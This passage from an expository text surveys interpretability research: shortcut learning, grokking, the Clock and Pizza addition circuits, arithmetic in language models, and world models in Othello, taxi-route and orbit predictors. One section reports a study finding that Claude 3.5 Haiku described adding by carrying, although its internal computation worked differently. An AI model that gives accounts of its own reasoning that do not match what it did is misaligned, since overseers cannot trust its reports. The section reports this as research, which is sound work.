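
Later work has narrowed the claim without overturning the experiment. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn anything useful, and Gabriel Goh, who found that a small part of the accuracy in the random version could come from robust features that had leaked into the altered pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs", meaning that they exploit flaws specific to one set of weights.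 Some adversarial examples therefore exploit real patterns, while others exploit defects in the model.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the invisible patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or whiskers. If so, the networks use some of the same evidence as people but give too much weight to small pieces of it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a higher standard for calling a feature real. It argues that if the patterns were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

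The experiment shows that a pattern no person can see can still be predictive, so being invisible doesn't make a pattern spurious. But it tested the networks on pictures from the same collections as the training pictures. The copyright tag would pass that kind of test too, since it predicted horses in both the training and test photographs in PASCAL. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness relative to a set of data, so a feature that is useful in one set may be worthless in another.

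A model can fail at its purpose even when it relies on a cue that works everywhere. Zech and colleagues mention X-rays of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. The tube is much easier to spot than the collapsed lung, so a network could learn to look for the tube instead. It might then do well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

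## How neural networks learned to add

Researchers have studied the weights of a small network that adds two numbers and worked out nearly the whole procedure it uses. The tests that exposed the shortcuts of the horse detector and the X-ray models don't show the whole procedure those models use to turn a picture into an answer. The addition network's method is sound and general, and it looks nothing like the one children learn at school.

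### A late jump in accuracy

The network adds modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. A sum that reaches 113 starts again from 0, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported that small networks learning tasks of this kind could fit their training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, the networks could get the new ones right as well. They called this late improvement grokking. The fewer examples a network had, the more training it needed.

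To find out what such a network learns, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in today's language models. They trained it on 30% of the pairs and held back the other 8,900 or so. The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

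### Numbers as angles

The network starts with less information about numbers than a child does. It receives each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues reconstructed the following procedure from the network's weights.

The network first places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers go round the circle once, in order, and with k = 2 they go round twice.

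It then combines the two numbers by identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The result is the point on the circle for a + b. A full turn leads back to the start, as addition modulo 113 requires, so the network never has to subtract 113.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

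This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The network adds up this value for several frequencies and outputs the c with the highest total.

A clock with seven hours is small enough to work through by hand. With k = 1, one hour is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. To add 5 and 4, we place them at 257.1° and 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The first identity gives 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. The angle with this cosine and sine is 102.9°, which is the position of 2. This is correct, because 5 + 4 = 9, which is 2 more than 7. The scores for all seven answers are as follows.

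| Answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The first frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but 1 and 3 come fairly close. The second frequency has different near misses, so adding the two scores raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. A larger lead matters much more with 113 numbers, where a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and some wrong answer 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6.

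### Taking frequencies away

To check that the network uses this formula, Nanda and colleagues first compared the formula with the network's scores for both right and wrong answers. The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 questions, about 1.4 million in all, and a weighted sum of five cosines reproduces 95% of the variation among them. Of the 512 neurons in the main layer, 433 mostly follow a single frequency.

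Interventions give better evidence. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its error rose considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they kept only the components built from those five, the error fell by 70%, presumably because the rest was noise or leftovers from earlier in training. They also edited the network's internal numbers, removing the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. The error then rose to 5.27, compared with 4.73 for a network that rates all 113 answers as equally likely.

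This goes further than the probes of AlphaZero, which found only correlations. Here the researchers correctly predicted how each kind of damage would affect the network.

Interventions also explain the late jump. At each stage of training, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured the error on the training pairs. Memorised answers don't depend on those frequencies in particular, so they should survive the removal, and for about the first 1,400 passes through the data they did. From then until pass 9,400, removing the frequencies raised the error more and more, although with the frequencies left in, the error on both training pairs and new pairs hardly changed. The network was gradually switching from memorised answers to calculated ones. It lost what remained of the memorised answers between passes 9,400 and 14,000, and only then started to do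 well on new pairs.

The reason is weight decay, a constant pull of all weights towards zero, which has the same effect as the last term in AlphaZero's training formula. Weight decay favours the trigonometric method because it needs smaller weights than a store of memorised sums. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the networks never switched from memorising to the trigonometric method. With enough training pairs, the errors on old and new pairs fell together, without a delay.

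An examiner who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have seen perfect recall and poor results on new questions, and would have concluded that it had only memorised, even though the general method was largely in place by then. Poor scores can therefore be misleading, as good scores were for the people who trusted the horse detector.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can learn different solutions even to a task this simple. They call the procedure above the Clock. It has to multiply numbers that come from the two inputs, for instance cos(wa) by cos(wb), and a transformer can do this with attention, the part that moves information between positions in the input. Zhong and colleagues trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention treated all positions alike. The network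 with ordinary attention learned the Clock, while the other learned a new procedure.

This second procedure, called the Pizza, works inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 2 lies on the line that runs from 12 through the centre to 6. The midpoints of 11 and 1 and of 4 and 8 lie on the same line, and all these pairs add up to 12. Pairs that add up to 1 on the clock, such as 3 and 10, have their midpoints on a line turned slightly from the first. Each sum has its own line, and the lines divide the face into slices like those of a pizza. The network only has to find the slice that contains the midpoint, which requires averages and absolute values but no multiplication of the inputs.

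The weak spot is the centre. The midpoint of 3 and 9 lies there, and so does that of 4 and 10, though the sums are 12 and 2. The score that the Pizza gives an answer is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first factor shrinks it when a and b are nearly opposite. On the seven-hour clock, 5 and 1 are nearly opposite at k = 1, where the first factor is 0.22. At k = 2 they are closer together and the factor is 0.90, so the second circle compensates for the first. The real network relies on extra circles in this way. It got 32.8% of the questions right when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4% with its three main circles. With one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

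Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with amounts of attention between these two extremes. Networks with little attention learned the Pizza, those with more learned the Clock, and the change was abrupt. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. All the networks in this comparison answered every test question correctly. This is a case of what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, but here researchers can write down both procedures.

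Many networks used neither method. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy in these experiments arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. These shares depend on the mix of settings Zhong and colleagues chose and would differ for ordinary transformers. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or in more complicated curves. These solutions are less well understood than the circle, and Zhong and colleagues left their analysis to future work.

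### Recognising the mathematics

Nobody had taught the network about rotations or expected it to use them. The researchers could decode its method because they recognised Fourier analysis, the technique of breaking a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. If they had known less mathematics, they might not have understood it. In *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on why the United States should keep training mathematicians, Park (2026) considers this the neglected lesson of the experiment. Park adds that the network was a toy model and that the leading systems are many orders of magnitude larger.

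Park is arguing for funding, but a later result supports the point. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, and earlier analyses had found that these networks used all frequencies at once, so their method seemed different and less readable. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they appeared this way because the analyses looked for the waves that suit addition. When analyzed with the corresponding tool for multiplication, a network trained modulo 113 shows only a few frequencies. The network turns multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

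The trick also works on the seven-hour clock, where the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 and then repeat. To multiply 6 by 4, we can write them as 3³ and 3⁴ and add the exponents to get 3⁷. Since the powers repeat every six steps, 3⁷ is the same as 3¹, so the answer is 3, which is correct because 24 is 3 more than 21. The method was already in the network, and people could read it once someone tried the right mathematics.

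This also limits what researchers can learn about machine methods in general from the decoded cases. A network that used mathematics unknown to people would remain unexplained, like most of those that Zhong and colleagues trained. The decoded examples are therefore bound to look more like human mathematics than a fair sample would.

### 36 + 59

Language models add without any of this special training. They learn from text, and arithmetic is a minor part of it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 without writing down any steps. Beforehand, it seemed reasonable to guess that the model had memorised a huge table of sums or that it used the longhand method from school.

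Claude does neither, and instead combines the results of two paths through the network. One path estimates the sum at about 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, using what is in effect a table for single digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. An estimate that is less than 5 off and an exact last digit always determine the sum. Claude doesn't need the carried 1 that takes the school method from 8 tens to 9, because the rough estimate already includes it.

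The model also uses its internal pattern for 6 plus 9 where there is no plus sign. In a list of academic references, the pattern was active when the model predicted the publication year for volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the pattern affects the answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is a correct way to add, but it isn't the method they had found inside the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own method of adding during training because no text could show it how to add within its own layers.

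The explanation is therefore poor evidence about the procedure. It is less certain how much the two differ, because Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. The interventions support the claim that the last-digit path contributes to the answer, but they are weaker evidence that nothing resembling a carry happens elsewhere in the network.

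### A bag of heuristics or a helix

Two studies of other language models seem to contradict each other. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four models on arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68, in which every number was between 0 and 1,000. To find the circuit, the set of parts that matters for arithmetic, they replaced the activity of one part of a model with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer shifted. When they held everything outside the circuit at its average activity, the model kept 96% of its preference for the right answer.

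Inside the circuit, the layers that produce the answer needed only about 200 neurons each, or 1.5%. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to other properties of the inputs or the result. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each slightly raise the score of 158, and these increases add up. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons with a pattern of this kind. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor use a robust algorithm.

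*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) concludes that three mid-sized language models do use an algorithm, the Clock, to add. The models represent each number as a point on a helix. The point's position along the axis gives the number's size, and its position around the axis repeats at a fixed interval, such as every ten. With an interval of ten, each unit is 36° of the circle. Adding the angles for 6 and 9, which are 216° and 324°, gives 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn. This is the angle for 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. The paper conjectures that models use circles because their representation of size is noisy, much as people prefer digits to slide rules when they want an exact answer. In a preliminary test, one of the models, GPT-J, would have been considerably less accurate if it had simply added sizes.

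GPT-J is also among the four models in which Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. The two descriptions may be largely compatible. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be detecting a position along the helix, and one that responds to numbers ending in 5 could be detecting a position around it. The modular network would also look like a collection of separate heuristics to someone who examined its neurons one at a time, since each responds to some repeating pattern. It counts as having one method because a short formula gives what the patterns should add up to for every pair of numbers.

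The dispute is therefore about whether such a formula exists for language models, and the percentages don't settle it. The 96% shows which parts of the model do the arithmetic, but not how they do it. The 91% is the share of neurons that overlapped sufficiently with a pattern on the researchers' list. Nikankin and colleagues had already considered evidence of waves in language models specially trained on arithmetic, and they regard the waves as one part of a more complex mechanism. They also built and tested their circuit only on sums that the models got right, so it explains correct answers better than mistakes.

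### August plus six months

A result from 2026 is harder to describe as a collection of unrelated tricks. The interpretability company Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, works out the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning 14 back into February, all in a single pass through the network. A person might instead count through the months or picture them in a circle.

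*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that the model uses the same base-10 addition for months, weekdays and hours. Because these all run in cycles, one might have expected a separate circle for each, like the one the modular network built for 113. Instead, the numbers lie on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Only the combination of circles identifies a number, since several numbers share each point on any one circle. For example, 4 and 14 share a point on the circle with period 10. The circle with period 20 separates them, but 14 and 34 share a point on it.

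The model uses one mechanism for several tasks that look different, which counts against the view that it has a loose collection of rules for particular kinds of sum. The mechanism is also strange, because a person who thought of the twelve months as a circle would not need the number 14.

### Longer numbers

The results so far concern small numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading language models of 2025 on longer numbers, and all of them did badly as the length grew. Two kinds of mistake made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The first is misaligning the two numbers, so that digits line up with the wrong digits. This often happens at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, perhaps because the models read numbers in chunks of several digits. The second is carrying wrongly in borderline cases, such as carrying a 1 when the digits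 add up to 9 or failing to carry when they add up to 10.

The carrying errors look independent of one another. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, its chance of correctly solving a sum with n borderline carries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For random digits, about a fifth of the columns are borderline. A model that got 2% of these wrong would get about 96% of ten-digit sums right, but only 68% of hundred-digit sums, even if it made no other mistakes.

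People make slips too, and someone who makes a carrying mistake once in fifty columns still understands addition. KataGo's misjudgement of rings was different, because it recurred reliably whenever the shape appeared. But the models' slips occur where the digits add up to 9 or 10, which is a clue to how they add. Someone who knows the table for single digits has no more trouble with 4 + 5 than with 2 + 3. A method that estimates whether a column is large enough to carry would go wrong at the border between 9 and 10, as the rough path for 36 + 59 would if its estimate were a little worse. This link is only plausible, because the errors alone don't show what happened inside the models. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes checking it by reading the column total and the carry a model is working with from its internal numbers, and comparing them with the correct ones.

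In small transformers trained on five-digit sums, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) finds separate steps that detect a carry, use it and pass it on. These networks write the answer from the left, so they have to detect carries before they write the digits for the columns that cause them. In 45,678 + 54,321, every column adds up to 9 and the answer is 99,999. If the second number is larger by one, a carry runs through all five columns and the answer is 100,000. The network has a step that recognises columns adding up to 9, which it needs to get the first digit right. Its method resembles longhand addition more than the Clock does, so the method a network learns depends on how the numbers are presented as well as on the task.

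### Which of these procedures amount to understanding

If understanding addition means succeeding on new cases, the modular network understands it within a very narrow range. It gets almost all of the 8,900 unseen pairs right, but it has no symbol for 113 and would need new training to add on a clock with 114 hours. The language models can answer a far greater variety of questions, but they become unreliable as the numbers grow.

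The modular network has a better claim to understanding in the second sense, which requires a compact procedure that mirrors the structure of the problem. Turning a circle by a and then by b is the same as turning it by a + b, and a full turn changes nothing. Those are the rules of addition on a clock, and the network applies them to pairs that were not in its training data. This is close to what Beckmann and Queloz mean by principled understanding. Researchers could also follow the network's switch from memorised sums to a circuit during training. The Pizza uses the structure of the circle too, though less cleanly, because it needs several circles to make up for one another's weaknesses.

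Llama's shared mechanism also has a good claim to count as understanding in this sense, at least for small numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* treats statements about a model's understanding as claims about its internal organisation, and gives this mechanism as an example of a circuit general enough to justify broader trust. It also warns that "the addition circuit" is a convenient name for many parallel calculations. For the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, the answer depends on whether the heuristics turn out to be parts of one method.

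None of these systems clearly understands addition in the third sense, which requires being able to explain what one knows. The modular network can only output a number. Claude can explain carrying the 1 well enough to help a pupil, but the researchers did not find that method behind its answer. Its ability to teach addition therefore seems to have little connection to its ability to add.

### From toy networks to large ones

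Researchers study small networks partly because they hope large ones work the same way. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call this the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar features and circuits appear across different models and tasks. Work on arithmetic gives it some support. Researchers first found circular representations of numbers in single-layer transformers. That led them to look for the same circles in language models trained on ordinary text, and they found them there too.

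The details carried over less well. The small network uses five frequencies that have no special meaning for people, while Llama's circles have periods that suit decimal numbers. Zhong and colleagues found different procedures even among networks that differed only in width or in the strength of their attention, so there is little reason to expect a much larger model to repeat any of them exactly. A toy model can suggest what to look for in a larger one, but it is riskier to assume that the larger one works the same way.

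The size of models is another obstacle. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one small circuit, and they point out that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that a person needs several hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, which they expect may widen as models grow. Addition is a favourable case because people know every correct answer and have studied the underlying mathematics for centuries.

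## Whether sequence models learn the world behind their data

Unlike the answer to 36 + 59, which depends only on the two numbers in the question, many sequences depend on something the model never sees. The legal moves in a board game depend on the position, and the turns a taxi can take depend on the city's streets, but a model trained to predict the next move or turn receives only the earlier ones. It may learn to represent the board or the streets, because they determine what can come next. Or it may instead learn local regularities that work for most sequences, such as which moves tend to follow which.

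Two lists of moves that lead to the same board allow exactly the same continuations, even if the moves came in a different order. A model that has learned the world behind the lists should therefore treat both the same way.

A sequence model can make mostly legal predictions without having learned the world behind its data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that ignores the board and always gives every column a probability of 1/7 makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

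### A board inside a list of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can recolour discs several squares away, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in such lists. Each square played was represented by one of 60 separate symbols. The input did not specify that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on a much smaller collection of championship games. On new games, the move rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time for the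 first version and 5.17% for the second. Before training, the rate was 93.29%.

To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and trained the network again. Its error rate on games it could not have seen was 0.02%. Different openings can lead to the same board, so this result is stronger evidence against memorised lists of moves than against memorised boards.

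They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal numbers. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer, only a little better than on an untrained network. The best two-layer probe was wrong on 1.7%. A more powerful probe might work out part of the board state itself, but the same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% of squares when applied to the untrained network. Most of the information must therefore have come from training.

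To find out whether the network uses this information to choose its moves, Li and colleagues edited the represented board. They picked a square, decided to turn its disc from white to black, for example, and adjusted the network's internal numbers x by small steps:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. The procedure resembles training, except that it changes the internal numbers for one position and leaves the weights alone. The edit had to be repeated in each later layer, because after a single edit the next layer tended to restore the original colour from information about the earlier moves.

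If the altered board allows N legal moves, the network's N most probable moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted an error for each illegal move among the network's N and each legal move missing from them. Judged by the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the network cannot have learned the legal moves for such boards from any game in its training.

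### Mine and yours

Because the linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the form is simple. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for black would have to read the same pattern in opposite ways on alternate turns, which a single weighted sum can't do.

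With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right for up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% when the labels were the colours. This scheme also lets the network use one set of rules instead of two, because a move is legal if it traps "yours" between two of "mine", whichever colour is playing. As with the networks that multiply, people could understand the method once they used the right description.

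The simpler code also made editing easier. When Nanda and colleagues added one vector to the network's internal numbers, in the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours", the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc just as reliably.

The board only partly explains how the network predicts legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happens more often towards the end. A simpler method may be good enough when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. The edits still changed the predicted moves in endgames, so the network seems to use the board alongside any other method.

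### How the network works out the board

Later work on individual neurons suggests that Othello-GPT computes the board with a large number of local rules. One neuron becomes active when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", because the opponent has probably just captured along that line. This rule is sometimes wrong, and neurons in later layers then correct it. It also applies only to that line, so the network needs separate rules for similar captures elsewhere on the board. Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Single neurons in three of the eight layers detect about three quarters of the 1,036 such patterns almost perfectly.

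A person who follows a game updates the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need a layer for each move to do the same, and a game can have 60 moves. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to work out the board from the whole list of moves, with many calculations in parallel. The local rules might still follow from a short general formula, as the adding network's neurons do, but nobody has found or ruled out such a formula for Othello-GPT.

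The network's representation of the board is well established and doesn't depend on one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

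### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model treats different histories alike when they lead to the same state. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated directions between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence consists of the origin, the destination, a list of compass directions such as north or southeast, and an end marker. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes computed after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

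All three models gave valid directions for at least 96% of new pairs of places. The first model found the shortest route 97% of the time. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from each model's internal numbers with at least 91% accuracy.

For the new test, Vafa and colleagues picked two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. They had the model continue the first route 30 times, then checked whether it would also accept those continuations after the second. The model accepted a continuation if it gave every turn a probability above 1%, and a single rejected turn counted as a failure for that pair of routes. Another test used routes that end in different places. Some continuations are possible from only one of those places, and the test measured how many of these the model accepted only after the correct route.

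| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The scores make the models' behaviour look worse than it is, because one disagreement in 30 is enough to fail. If disagreements occurred at random, a model that accepted 98% of the continuations would score about 50%, and one that accepted 93% would score about 10%. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the random-walk model scored 100%. The last column also penalizes models trained on shortest routes for giving a legal but pointless turn a probability below 1%, which is reasonable given their training. The same-place test doesn't have this problem, because the shortest way onward from a corner is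 the same however the taxi got there.

### An impossible map and a wrong turn

To illustrate these inconsistencies, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that a model's directions would require. They kept the real intersections and, wherever possible, the real streets. When a model gave a turn that does not exist, they added a street in that direction and chose the end point that let the rest of the route work for as long as possible. The map for the random-walk model contained streets labelled northwest that run east, and others that would need flyovers across whole blocks.

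A model with a perfect map that made occasional random errors would also produce some false streets. To test this explanation, Vafa and colleagues inserted random errors into correct directions at the model's own error rate and drew the map again. The new map looked much more like Manhattan than the one drawn from the model's directions, so the model's errors were not random. The strange map shows what the streets would have to be like for the model's directions to be right. Nobody found it inside the model, and the model may have no single map at all.

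This matters in practice when a driver has to leave the planned route. At each turn, with a fixed probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue. A valid route to the destination always remained.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
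| Valid routes, trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The training sequences for shortest routes had about 40 items on average. If the test routes were about as long, a 1% chance of a forced turn at each step would affect about a third of them. About a third failed, so one forced turn was apparently enough to ruin most of the routes it affected.

The random-walk model did far better, although it was never trained to find good routes. Its training data covered many kinds of situations that a shortest route avoids. It was also larger than the shortest-route model and trained on about 30 times as many sequences, but size can't be the main reason. The model trained with simulated traffic was as large as the random-walk model and trained on ten times as many sequences as the shortest-route model, yet it did no better than the shortest-route model in the same-place test.

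The same contrast appears in Othello. Vafa and colleagues ran their test on the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and the other on championship games, which cover only a small part of what the rules allow. The network trained on random games scored 98% for giving the same continuations to the same board, and the one trained on championship games scored 0%. When each turn had a 10% chance of a forced random move, the first still played 97% of games legally to the end, and the second only 5%.

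Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models of the time on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it treated them as equivalent in only 21% of cases. In the rest, it accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other.

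### Good orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted the planets' positions very accurately but didn't explain why orbits have that shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that can predict orbits has also learned the law behind them.

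Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights to continue 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a solar system with up to ten planets. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new systems. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

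Vafa and colleagues examined what a model learns from further training, instead of using probes to look for a fixed pattern inside it. A learner that sees only a few examples has to extrapolate, and its inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others. A physicist who knows Newton's laws would explain a few new measurements of a planet in terms of its mass, position and velocity. If a model has the same knowledge, a little further training on such measurements should lead it to a rule that depends on the same quantities.

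The inductive-bias probe turns this into a procedure. The researchers make up a small data set D in which every output depends only on the true state φ(x), train a copy of the model on it, and record the copy's predictions m_D for other inputs. They repeat this with many data sets. When there is a limited number of states and each output is 0 or 1, as in their tests on Othello, two quantities summarise the results:

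R = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

The first measure is high if the model makes the same prediction for inputs with the same state, and the second is high if it often makes different predictions for inputs with different states. Both are necessary because a model that always gives the same answer scores perfectly on the first and fails the second.

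Positions and velocities vary continuously, so the orbit experiment compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple learner given the true state. After training on 100 small data sets, the transformer often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in similar states.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

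F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The positions alone could not have revealed the force, because a light planet and a somewhat heavier one follow practically the same path. The researchers therefore included two correct forces from every test system in the training data. Within one system only r changes, so a model that knew the law could have worked out the rest.

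The model's predictions were poor. To find the law behind them, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same method recovered Newton's law all five times when applied to the oracle's predictions.

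Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample. The formulas show that the model did not extrapolate by Newton's law, but they are poor evidence that it contains five other laws, since a program that has to fit a short formula to bad predictions will always return one. The oracle's task was also easier, because it received the masses, positions and velocities directly. Still, the researchers found similar failures in a simpler setting with two bodies of comparable mass, so the planets' small masses don't explain the result.

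A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of 2025. Each model received 450 positions along a planet's path, with the correct force values for ten of them, and had to predict the rest without being told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. These models can all state Newton's law, so the test measured whether they recognised it in a table of numbers. The experiment covered five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

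### A transformer that computes forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to this work in *From Kepler to Newton*, arguing that the training set-up made Newton's law very hard to find. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. As with the numbers in the adding network, nothing indicated which symbols were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained model, the best linear estimate of the coordinates from its representations of the symbols accounted for only 86% of the variation in the true values. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Newton's law depends on distance, so a model that can't measure distances precisely will struggle to learn it.

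Liu and colleagues replaced the symbols with the coordinates themselves. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that built up from one prediction to the next, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the model learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted orbits better than the best models that used symbols.

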